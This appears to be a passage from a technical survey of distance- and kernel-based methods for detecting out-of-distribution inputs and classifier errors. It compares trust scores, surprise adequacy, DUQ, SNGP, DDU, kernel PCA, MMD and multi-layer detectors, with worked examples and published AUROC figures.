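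*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides independent figures. Its AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, so it measures error detection rather than OOD detection. Each cell gives the figure for softmax confidence (or its equivalent in the other classifiers), then the figure for the trust score.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
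|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 0.853 / 0.958 | 0.939 / 0.910 | 0.907 / 0.885 |
| Landsat (satellite data) | 0.881 / 0.916 | 0.903 / 0.885 | 0.844 / 0.881 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.652 / 0.616 | 0.689 / 0.597 | 0.690 / 0.602 |

The trust score clearly helped logistic regression on two datasets, probably because nearest neighbours can follow a curved border between classes that a linear model cannot. Confidence was better every time with the random forest. On images, the trust score did better on MNIST (0.964 against 0.905) and CIFAR-10 (0.870 against 0.837), and the two tied on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The gain on CIFAR-10 contrasts with Jiang and colleagues' result, so the benefit seems to depend on the network as well as the data.

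### Surprise adequacy

Software testers want to know which inputs are worth adding to a test set. For this purpose, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measured how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. Their *distance-based surprise adequacy* first finds x_a, the training example closest to x among those that the network assigns to x's predicted class. It then finds x_b, the example closest to x_a among those that the network assigns to other classes. With a(x) for the activations, the score is

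DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x_a)‖ / ‖a(x_a) − a(x_b)‖.

The denominator of surprise adequacy is a distance from the training example x_a, whereas the trust score measures both distances from the input. As an input moves away from the training data, the numerator grows without limit, but the denominator cannot exceed the largest distance between training examples. Surprise adequacy therefore also flags far OOD inputs. The score still depends on the other classes. An input at distance 1 from x_a scores 0.5 if the nearest training example of another class is 2 away from x_a, but only 0.1 if that example is 10 away.

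Kim and colleagues tested the score on *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes designed to cause a network to make mistakes. When computed from all the activations, the score separated these from ordinary images with AUROCs of 0.970 to 0.994 on MNIST and 0.717 to 0.928 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Using a single layer often improved the CIFAR-10 results, but the best layer varied by attack. The last hidden layer was best for three of the five attacks, and an early layer for another.

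Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, partly reproduced these results by training 100 networks on MNIST. The AUROC averaged 0.971 for adversarial examples and 0.835 for realistic corruptions such as changed contrast, and varied little between networks. Detection of adversarial examples was almost as good with a random third of the training examples. They also tried keeping only the least surprising training examples, to remove outliers as Jiang and colleagues' first step does. This worked slightly worse than random sampling, though MNIST has few outliers to remove.

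The evidence is less favourable when the goal is to find misclassified inputs. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 100 networks for each of four datasets and ranked the test inputs by several scores. They measured how early the misclassified inputs appeared in each ranking, on a scale where random order gives about 50%.

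| Test data | Mahalanobis distance within predicted class | Surprise adequacy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.9% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64.3% | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 61.2% | 70.8% |
| IMDb film reviews | 65.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% |

The three methods ranked in the same order on all four datasets after the researchers added corrupted inputs. Softmax confidence found errors best, followed by comparing the predicted class with the other classes, and then by distance to the predicted class alone. Softmax confidence was also much faster, taking about one second for an MNIST test set, compared with 1,060 seconds for surprise adequacy.

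Xiong and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance was poor at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.759 on MNIST and 0.557 on CIFAR-10. A 2026 paper, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, likewise cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors.

### Weighting the neighbours

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, used the k nearest training examples from all classes together. Each neighbour xⱼ has a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from x in the embedding f, and the confidence is the share of the total weight that belongs to the predicted class ŷ:

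D(x) = Σ_{j: yⱼ = ŷ} exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖).

The denominator sums over all k neighbours, and the numerator sums over only those with the predicted label. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the score unchanged, although Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe it as a measure of local density. If all k neighbours have the predicted label, the score is 1 however far away they are.

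If the two centres are the only neighbours, the score is 1/(1 + exp(d₁ − d₂)), where d₂ is the distance to the other class. The table shows the three criteria applied to the example, again using each class's centre to represent the class.

| Point | Trust score | Surprise adequacy | Neighbour-weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.731 |
| Q | 3.16 | 0.33 | 0.987 |
| (−60, 0) | 1.10 | 10 | 0.998 |

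The point farthest from the training data gets the lowest trust score and by far the highest surprise, but also the highest neighbour-weighted confidence. This confidence depends on the difference between the distances, which reaches its maximum of 6 on that side of class 1.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that the score works best when the network is trained to produce a suitable embedding. They tried adding a term to the training objective that pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes pairs from different classes at least 25 apart. They also tried *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from altered images alongside the originals. The table gives AUROCs for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Entropy, the simple alternative to the score, measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

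| Training | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, neighbours | STL-10, entropy | STL-10, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.833 | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| With distance term | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.816 | 0.863 |

In an ordinarily trained network, entropy was better than the neighbour-based score on both datasets, so the score is a weak choice for adding to an existing classifier. The score's best result on CIFAR-100, 0.853, is barely above entropy's best of 0.851, but its lead on STL-10 is larger. The pattern was similar for OOD detection with STL-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. There, the neighbour-based score was 0.798 against 0.810 for entropy after ordinary training, and 0.901 against 0.870 after adversarial training.

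The embedding can also come from another network. In tests with pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, the score reached 0.876 when an ordinary network made the predictions and the distances were measured in the embedding of a network trained with the distance term. The score reached 0.775 with two ordinary networks, each using its own embedding.

### Learning how much the neighbours should count

The three criteria above use fixed formulas, although neighbours are more informative in some datasets and classes than in others. Xiong and colleagues' method, *NeighborAgg*, learns how much weight to give them. For each class c, it finds the K nearest training examples n_c1 to n_cK and turns their distances into similarities,

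s_ck = exp(−‖f(x) − f(n_ck)‖).

It collects the similarities for all classes in a vector h and the classifier's class probabilities in a vector p. A small neural network combines the two:

t = softmax( Wᵀ σ([W_h h, W_p p]) ),

where σ is a simple non-linear function and the square brackets join two vectors into one. The entry of t for the predicted class is the trustworthiness score. The method learns the matrices W, W_h and W_p from labelled validation examples, so that t gives a high probability to the true class.

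On the three tabular datasets, NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than both confidence and the trust score with all three classifiers. The gain over the better of the two ranged from 0.004 for credit card defaults with a random forest to 0.043 for letters with a neural network. On images, NeighborAgg and the trust score tied at 0.964 on MNIST, and NeighborAgg's lead on CIFAR-10, 0.875 against 0.870, was smaller than the variation between runs. NeighborAgg also had the advantage of learning from the validation labels.

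The learned weights give some support to the idea behind the method. On the Landsat data, classes whose neighbours had low weights tended to have high weights for the classifier's output, with a correlation of −0.90. In a separate test, leaving out either source of information also worsened the results on all seven tabular datasets.

NeighborAgg does not solve far OOD detection. As an input moves away from all the training data, every similarity in h tends to zero, and the score comes to depend only on p, the classifier's own probabilities. Validation examples from the training distribution don't train the method to flag inputs whose similarities are all near zero.

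### When to add an absolute distance

Adding an absolute distance may make it harder to detect a classifier's errors when all inputs come from the training distribution. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this with a ten-class image classifier. Combining softmax confidence with entropy gave an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors, and adding a feature distance lowered it to 0.881. This was a single run, but it agrees with the poor results of the Mahalanobis distance in the earlier comparisons.

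A ratio of distances to different classes is not enough if unknown classes or faulty inputs may occur, because an unfamiliar object can easily land on the outer side of a known class, away from all the other classes, and get a high trust score. *SHRUG-FM* (2025), a reliability check for models that analyse satellite images, therefore computes two signals from the embedding. One divides the distance to the nearest cluster centre by the average distance within that cluster, and the other compares how close the input is to that centre with how close it is to all the others.

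Some recent methods use the classifier, rather than the training examples, to measure an input's distance to the other classes. *RAT* (2025) uses the *robust radius*, which is how much an input can change before its predicted class changes, as a confidence score for finding errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures how far an embedding must move to reach each of the other classes and normalises this by the embedding's distance to the mean of the training data. This normalised distance is still relative, so it doesn't replace checking whether the input resembles the training data.

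The two checks usually work better separately than added into one score, because a very high trust score could otherwise compensate for a large distance. In the small example, a detector that accepts an input only if its squared Mahalanobis distance is at most 5.99 and its trust score is at least 1.3 would accept P and reject both Q and (−60, 0) as unfamiliar. Two checks that each accept 95% of ID inputs may together accept as few as 90%, so each needs a more lenient threshold to keep the overall rate at 95%. Separate checks also help the user decide what to do next. If an input lies between two classes, the user can reexamine those two labels, while an unfamiliar input may need a label that the classifier doesn't have.

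## Kernels in learned embedding spaces

A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's neighbour weights, which fall exponentially with distance, are one example. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2ℓ²) ),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ controls how fast it falls.

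Every valid kernel corresponds to a map φ into another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions, where k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). Multiplying out ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² gives a squared distance that requires only the kernel:

d²(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y).

If k is the ordinary inner product, this is the squared Euclidean distance. For the Gaussian kernel it is 2 − 2k(x, y), which never exceeds 2.

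### When a kernel changes the ranking

In the small example, with a length scale of 2, the similarity to the centre of class 1 is exp(−6.25/8) = 0.46 for P and exp(−4/8) = 0.61 for Q. The kernel distances are 1.04 and 0.89, so P is still farther than Q. A Gaussian kernel falls as the Euclidean distance grows, so applying it to a single centre never changes the ranking of inputs by distance.

The ranking can change if the detector averages the similarity over many training examples. The table assumes many examples from class 1.

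| Similarity to class 1 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| To the centre, ℓ = 2 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Average over examples, ℓ = 2 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Average over examples, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.003 |

The average kernel value reflects the shape of the training data, in finer detail when the length scale is shorter. It is proportional to an estimate of the training data's density. Neighbour distance also estimates density, but it measures the radius that contains a fixed number of examples, whereas the kernel measures how much data lies within a fixed radius.

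The other way to change the ranking is to learn a map and apply the kernel to its output.

### DUQ: one centre per class

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced a classifier's softmax with one kernel per class. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), learns a matrix W_c and a centre e_c for each class c and computes

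K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ),

where f(x) is the embedding, n the number of dimensions of the centre and σ the length scale. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c, and an input is suspect if even that value is low. Training pushes K_c towards 1 for the true class and towards 0 for the others. Each centre is a running average of its class's mapped embeddings.

The matrix can do the same job as whitening. If it halved the first coordinate of the small example and doubled the second, then with n = 2 and σ = 1 the similarity would be 0.68 for P and 0.02 for Q. But a matrix that dropped the second coordinate would classify just as well, and Q would again collapse onto the centre of class 1. DUQ tries to prevent such feature collapse by adding a *gradient penalty* to the training objective:

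λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1 )².

The gradient measures how much the summed similarities change when the input changes slightly. The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages too little sensitivity as well as too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of its effect speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each point. For example, a function that returns the first of its two inputs has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty even though it ignores the second input.

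When CIFAR-10 was the ID data and house numbers were the OOD data, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so the kernel layer made detection worse without the penalty. The penalty lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened each pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. With clothing pictures as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, the best penalty raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and stronger penalties lowered it.

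### SNGP and DUE: Gaussian-process output layers

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. After training, it gives a variance for each new input as well as a prediction. If K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, k_x the similarities between x and each training example, and s² is the variance of the noise in the labels, the variance at x is

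v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k_x.

Suppose the only training example lies at the centre of class 1, ℓ is 2 and s² is 0.1. The formula reduces to 1 − k²/1.1, which is 0.81 for P and 0.67 for Q. Far from the example, the variance approaches 1. With a single example, the ranking again matches Euclidean distance. Adding a second example at (2, 0) lowers the variance at P to 0.14 but leaves it at about 0.66 at Q. The variance therefore depends on where the training data lie, without an explicit model of each class.

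An exact calculation for 50,000 training images would require inverting a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, approximates the kernel with D *random features*,

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b),

where h(x) is the embedding and W and b are random numbers that stay fixed. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel. The class scores are then a linear function of φ(x), and with D = 1,024 the matrix to invert has only about a million entries. SNGP divides each class score by √(1 + πv(x)/8), so a high variance makes the softmax less confident. In a two-class problem with a score of 4, a variance of 10 would lower the confidence from 98% to 86%.

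Liu and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. The training data doesn't constrain the true labels of OOD inputs, so the safest prediction for them gives every class equal probability. The best overall prediction is then a mixture of the model's prediction and this uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input is ID. If the model gives one of ten classes 90% and the input is 50% likely to be ID, the mixture gives that class 50%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too cautious when an unknown class resembles a known one, such as pickup trucks for a classifier that knows trucks.

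DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper on feature collapse, summarises the training data with a small set of learned *inducing points* in the embedding. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10. The points start at the centres of clusters of training embeddings, so with ten points for ten classes, the method may differ little from measuring distances to class centres.

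The 2021 paper criticises SNGP's approximation because it uses a fixed number of random features, and therefore a fixed number of weights. Enough data will determine all the weights, so the variance eventually shrinks even in regions without data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high after 1,000 examples but close to zero after a million, whereas DUE's stayed high. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and found that, away from the data, predictions made with inducing points depended on where the points lay and did not return to zero as those of an exact Gaussian process would. These tests identify possible failures but don't show how much they matter for images.

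### Preserving distances on the way to the embedding

A Gaussian process can only measure distances in the embedding it receives. Training it together with the embedding network can make that embedding worse, because the objective favors a small determinant of K + s²I, where K is the kernel matrix and s² is the noise variance. For two training examples with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + s²)² − k². With s² = 0.1, it falls from 1.21 when the examples are unrelated (k = 0) to 0.21 when they coincide (k = 1), so moving examples together can improve the objective.

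SNGP and DUE counter this with a *bi-Lipschitz constraint*, which bounds how much the network h may shrink or stretch any distance:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound rules out mapping two different inputs to the same embedding. The upper bound stops tiny changes from causing large jumps.

*Residual connections* make such bounds possible. A residual block adds a learned correction to its input, h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor α, then moving the input by δ moves g(x) by at most αδ, so the output moves by between (1 − α)δ and (1 + α)δ. Over B blocks, the distance changes by a factor between (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B.

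*Spectral normalisation* limits α. It estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector and, if this exceeds a limit c, scales the matrix down so that the factor equals c. Scaling alone only limits stretching, and the lower bound also requires the residual connection, so the method does not work for every architecture.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Over 12 blocks, α = 0.1 gives lower and upper bounds of 0.28 and 3.1, but α = 0.5 gives 0.0002 and 130. At α = 1 the lower bound is zero, since the correction g(x) = −x would map every input to the same point. DUE uses c = 3, the lowest limit that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Image networks also contain layers that reduce resolution, which van Amersfoort and colleagues point out are not bi-Lipschitz. Liu and colleagues agree that strictly preserving distances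 is impossible when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the input, and say it would probably be undesirable anyway.

Spectral normalisation takes much less computation than DUQ's gradient penalty. In the 2021 comparison, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, while SNGP and DUE took about the same time as the ordinary network. DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary network. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the original SNGP paper, reports that computing the variance adds only a small overhead at prediction time.

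### How much the constraint contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. The table shows AUROCs averaged over ten training runs. The models were a Wide ResNet for the images, BERT for the CLINC150 requests and a convolutional network for the DNA sequences.

| ID data and OOD data | Ordinary network | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
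| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CLINC150, known and unknown intents | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Known and unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, nearly all the improvement came from the Gaussian process. The largest gain from adding normalisation to it was 0.011, about half the standard deviation between runs. The image networks already had residual connections, which may have preserved distances well enough without normalisation. On text and DNA, normalisation helped with or without the Gaussian process.

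Preserving input distances is also of doubtful value for images. Darkening a CIFAR image moves it farther in pixel space than adding a small new object does, and a network that preserved distances would carry this fault into the embedding. The DUQ paper gives the example of a model that has learned to ignore one of its two inputs, which then takes an extreme value. The detector should react if that input is a medical measurement but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training data cannot show which case applies.

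Liu and colleagues reply that the constraint only needs to hold approximately, so the network can still shrink irrelevant differences. They recommend combining it with *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of each example so that the network learns which changes don't affect the meaning. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, augmentation raised the AUROC of the Gaussian process from 0.964 to 0.978 without normalisation, and from 0.960 to 0.976 with it. These results support augmentation but give no reason to add the constraint for images. If the constraint is loose enough for the network to discard brightness, the network may also be able to discard the feature that would reveal an unknown class.

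Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, object that small Lipschitz constants can themselves cause feature collapse. They cite a theorem about a function f that stretches distances by at most τ. If its inputs are normally distributed with variance σ² in each direction, then

P( |f(x) − E f(x)| > s ) ≤ 2 exp( −s² / (2τ²σ²) ).

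With σ = 1 and s = 3, the bound is 2.2% for τ = 1 and about 3 in 100 million for τ = 0.5, so the outputs are concentrated more tightly around their mean when τ is smaller. But halving every embedding halves both τ and the distances to OOD inputs. The ranking by distance stays the same, and a kernel with half the length scale gives exactly the same similarities as before. The theorem therefore does not establish that OOD inputs become harder to separate. That depends on how unevenly the network shrinks different directions.

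Zhang and colleagues' alternative, DDAR, compares the embedding with a set of learned prototypes by the angle between vectors, then applies DUQ's kernel to the results. It works without residual connections, and they report that it outperforms other methods that use a single network. They describe the prototype layer as "distance preserving", but the inequality they prove bounds distances only from above, so a function that maps everything to one point also satisfies it. The layer gives the same output for any two embeddings that point in the same direction, because the angle ignores a vector's length.

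### DDU: a Gaussian density on constrained features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a constrained network needs a special output layer at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and uses the total density,

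q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of class c in the training data. A low density marks an input as OOD. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector is similar, but it gives all classes the same covariance and uses only the nearest one. In the small example the density at P is about 2,000 times the density at Q.

The table gives the AUROCs from three papers that tested these methods with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as OOD data. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, ten in Liu and colleagues' tests and five in the other two papers.

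| Method | Liu and colleagues | Van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | – | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | – | 0.958 | – |
| DDU | – | – | 0.979 |
| Ensemble | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.977 |

SNGP scored 0.014 higher than an ordinary network in its own authors' tests, 0.008 higher in the second paper, and no higher in the third. Each paper's own method has the highest score in the table among those that use a single network, but similar methods that the table leaves out scored slightly higher in two of the papers: the Gaussian process without normalisation in Liu and colleagues' tests (0.964) and an older Gaussian-process method, retrained with DUE's constraint, in the 2021 paper (0.959). The last two papers share authors with the DUQ paper, so they are independent checks of SNGP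 but not of DUQ. Janis Postels and colleagues compared methods of this kind in 2021 and found that they detected OOD inputs well but gave poorly calibrated uncertainty when the inputs shifted gradually.

DDU also did well on the other small-image tests, with an AUROC of 0.913 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.894 for softmax. It was much weaker on ImageNet, where the OOD images came from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because classifiers label them with high confidence. DDU scored 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider one, while ensembles of three networks scored 0.555 and 0.580, and softmax was at chance. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored 0.517. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for the constraint, but VGG-16 differs from the ResNets in other ways, and they concede that residual connections alone may explain part of the benefit.

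DDU's clearest advantage is that it separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. DUQ cannot do this well, because an input halfway between two class centres has a low similarity to both, just like an input far from every class. DDU uses the softmax to measure ambiguity and the density only to measure unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by using several methods to select which handwritten digits to label next from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. With 240 labelled digits, the classifier trained on those selected by DDU was 70% accurate. Accuracy never exceeded about 50% when digits were selected by softmax uncertainty, presumably because many of them were ambiguous and the network learned little from them.

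These methods are still in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DDU and DUQ, and its DUQ settings have the same length scale (0.1) and penalty weight (0.5) as the original CIFAR-10 experiment. However, results with pretrained models make the constraint look less important than it did in 2020. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Barkley and colleagues' single Gaussian on DINOv3 embeddings did better than DDU (0.970) without the constraint. DINOv3 learned from far more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect, but it suggests that better training data can improve the embedding more than the constraint does.

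### Kernel principal component analysis

Distance to a flat subspace, as in DIME, misses inputs that lie far out along the subspace, such as (1000, 0) in the small example. *Kernel principal component analysis* avoids this by fitting the subspace to the mapped points φ(x) instead. A flat subspace in the mapped space can correspond to a curved, bounded region in the embedding.

The calculation needs only the kernel. In the version that leaves out centring the data, let a_j be the eigenvectors of K, each of length 1, and λ_j their eigenvalues. Keeping the q largest components, the squared residual is

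r²(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_{j ≤ q} (a_jᵀ k_x)² / λ_j.

With a Gaussian kernel, (1000, 0) has practically no similarity to any training example, so the sum is zero and the residual is 1, its maximum.

The Gaussian process's variance has almost the same form. Written with the same eigenvectors, it subtracts (a_jᵀ k_x)² / (λ_j + s²) for every component. Kernel principal component analysis drops the small components, while the Gaussian process reduces their influence gradually. With a single training example at the centre of class 1, the squared residual is 1 − k², or 0.79 for P and 0.63 for Q, close to the Gaussian process's variances of 0.81 and 0.67.

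Heiko Hoffmann proposed this residual for detecting novel inputs in 2007. Like the exact Gaussian process, it requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of training examples. Kun Fang and colleagues avoided this matrix in 2024 by scaling a network's embeddings to length 1, computing random features like SNGP's, and applying ordinary principal component analysis to those features. The detector then needs to store the main directions instead of the training examples.

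### Testing a batch with maximum mean discrepancy

Sometimes a user wants to know whether a whole batch of inputs has shifted. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, every image may change a little without any of them looking unusual by itself. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two samples by the distance between their average mapped points:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 mean k(x, y),

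where x and x′ are training examples and y and y′ come from the new batch. This is the kernel distance from the start of the section, with averages in place of single similarities. To decide whether a value is large, one can pool the two samples, split them at random many times and see how often a random split gives a larger value.

Suppose the second coordinate of every new member of class 1 increases by 0.5, which is one standard deviation. Most of these inputs would pass a Mahalanobis distance test. With a length scale of 2, the shift gives an MMD² of 0.030, while chance variation in a batch of 100 contributes about 0.005, so the MMD test should detect it easily. MMD can also detect a batch that is too uniform. If every input in a batch is a copy of the class centre, each has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but the MMD² is 0.17.

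A single OOD input barely changes the result of this test. Replacing one of 100 ordinary inputs with Q adds only about 0.00007 to the expected MMD², because a small share of unusual inputs raises MMD² in proportion to the square of that share. For a batch of one input, the first two terms of the formula are constant, and MMD ranks inputs exactly as their average similarity to the training data does.

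## Distances in the activations of several layers

A detector that measures distance only in the last embedding can't use information the network has already discarded. In the small example, adding a layer that drops the second coordinate would reduce Q's squared Mahalanobis distance from 16 to 0, so a detector could flag Q only if it also measured distance in the earlier layer.

### What each depth retains

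The early layers of an image classifier respond to edges, colours and fine textures. Middle layers combine these into shapes and parts of objects, and late layers mostly retain what separates the known classes. A noisy photograph of a cat can therefore be far from the training data in an early layer and close to it in a late one, if the network has learned to recognise cats despite noise. A clean photograph of an unknown animal will probably be close to the training data in the early layers, since its edges and colours resemble those of other photographs.

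Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so a late layer cannot contain information that the early layers lack. Distance in an early layer can still miss an unusual object because it adds up many differences unrelated to the object. These can hide the difference that matters, just as ordinary variation in 3,072 coordinates hides a large shift in one.

In experiments on small images, early layers have often been better than later ones for detecting far OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance after each block of layers in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The early blocks often did better than the final features at detecting scenes from LSUN and pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, found early layers more informative for every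 combination of network, ID data and OOD data they tried. But much of this OOD data was larger pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size, and Jihoon Tack and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the shrinking left traces detectable from simple pixel statistics. These traces may explain part of the early layers' advantage.

### From several layers to one score

A detector that uses several layers needs four steps.

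1. Reduce each layer's activations to a vector. A convolutional layer has many *channels*, each of which gives the response of one learned filter at every position in the image. A common choice is to keep only the average of each channel. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, this reduces 65,536 values to 64.
2. Compute a distance in each layer, using class centres, a covariance matrix or neighbours from that same layer.
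3. Put the distances on a common scale by comparing each one with its usual values for ID inputs that were not in the training data.
4. Combine them, for instance by taking their sum, their maximum or a weighted average.

The third step matters because layers differ in size. For Gaussian classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input has a mean of about 64 and a standard deviation of about 11 in a layer with 64 features, and a mean of about 512 and a standard deviation of about 32 in a layer with 512. Suppose an input's squared distance is 121 in the small layer, five standard deviations above the mean, and 512 in the large one. If the two distances vary independently, their sum of 633 is only 1.7 standard deviations above its mean of 576. If the detector first subtracts each layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the sum is 5, which is 3.5 standard deviations above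 its mean of 0.

The sum is the better choice if an OOD input is likely to affect many layers, and the maximum is better if it is likely to affect only a few. Suppose there are twelve layers with independent scores. If one score is five standard deviations above its mean, the sum rises by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations, but the deviation is easy to detect from the maximum. If all twelve scores are one standard deviation above their means, the sum is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean, while the maximum hardly stands out. In a real network, the scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so summing them helps less than this calculation suggests.

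### Weights learned from known OOD data

Lee and colleagues combined the layers with learned weights. If M_ℓ(x) is the Mahalanobis distance in layer ℓ, the score is

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

They learned the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression, which fits a linear model to predict whether an input is ID or OOD. They fitted it on 1,000 images from the ID dataset and 1,000 from the same OOD dataset on which they then tested the detector. A layer that does not help to separate ID from OOD inputs gets a weight near zero.

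This procedure assumes that one knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned the detector without any OOD data, using ID images and their adversarial versions. The table gives the FPR95 for both kinds of tuning, converted from the share of OOD images that Lee and colleagues report as detected.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Tuned on the same OOD data | Tuned on adversarial images |
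|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 17.5% | 37.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 8.6% | 8.6% |

In the worst case, the detector accepted seven times as many house numbers when none were used for tuning. The full method's AUROC of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers also came from tuning on house numbers. Tuning on adversarial images instead gave 0.955. The tuning also set the size of the pixel changes made before scoring, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

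The left-hand figures overstate how well the detector would do on unfamiliar OOD data. The right-hand figures are not a neutral estimate either, because adversarial images may be poor substitutes for other kinds of OOD input. Tuning on one OOD dataset and testing on several unrelated ones would be more informative. According to Sastry and Oore, detectors of this kind do not transfer between OOD datasets or between networks.

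### Do the neighbours agree on the label?

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the labels of an input's neighbours instead of the distances to them. In every layer, their method finds the k training examples whose activations are most similar to the input's by cosine similarity. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_ℓ (number of the k neighbours in layer ℓ whose label is not j).

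The method compares this count with the counts for labelled examples kept out of training. The share of those examples with a count at least as high is a conformal p-value for label j. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that value is the *credibility* of the prediction.

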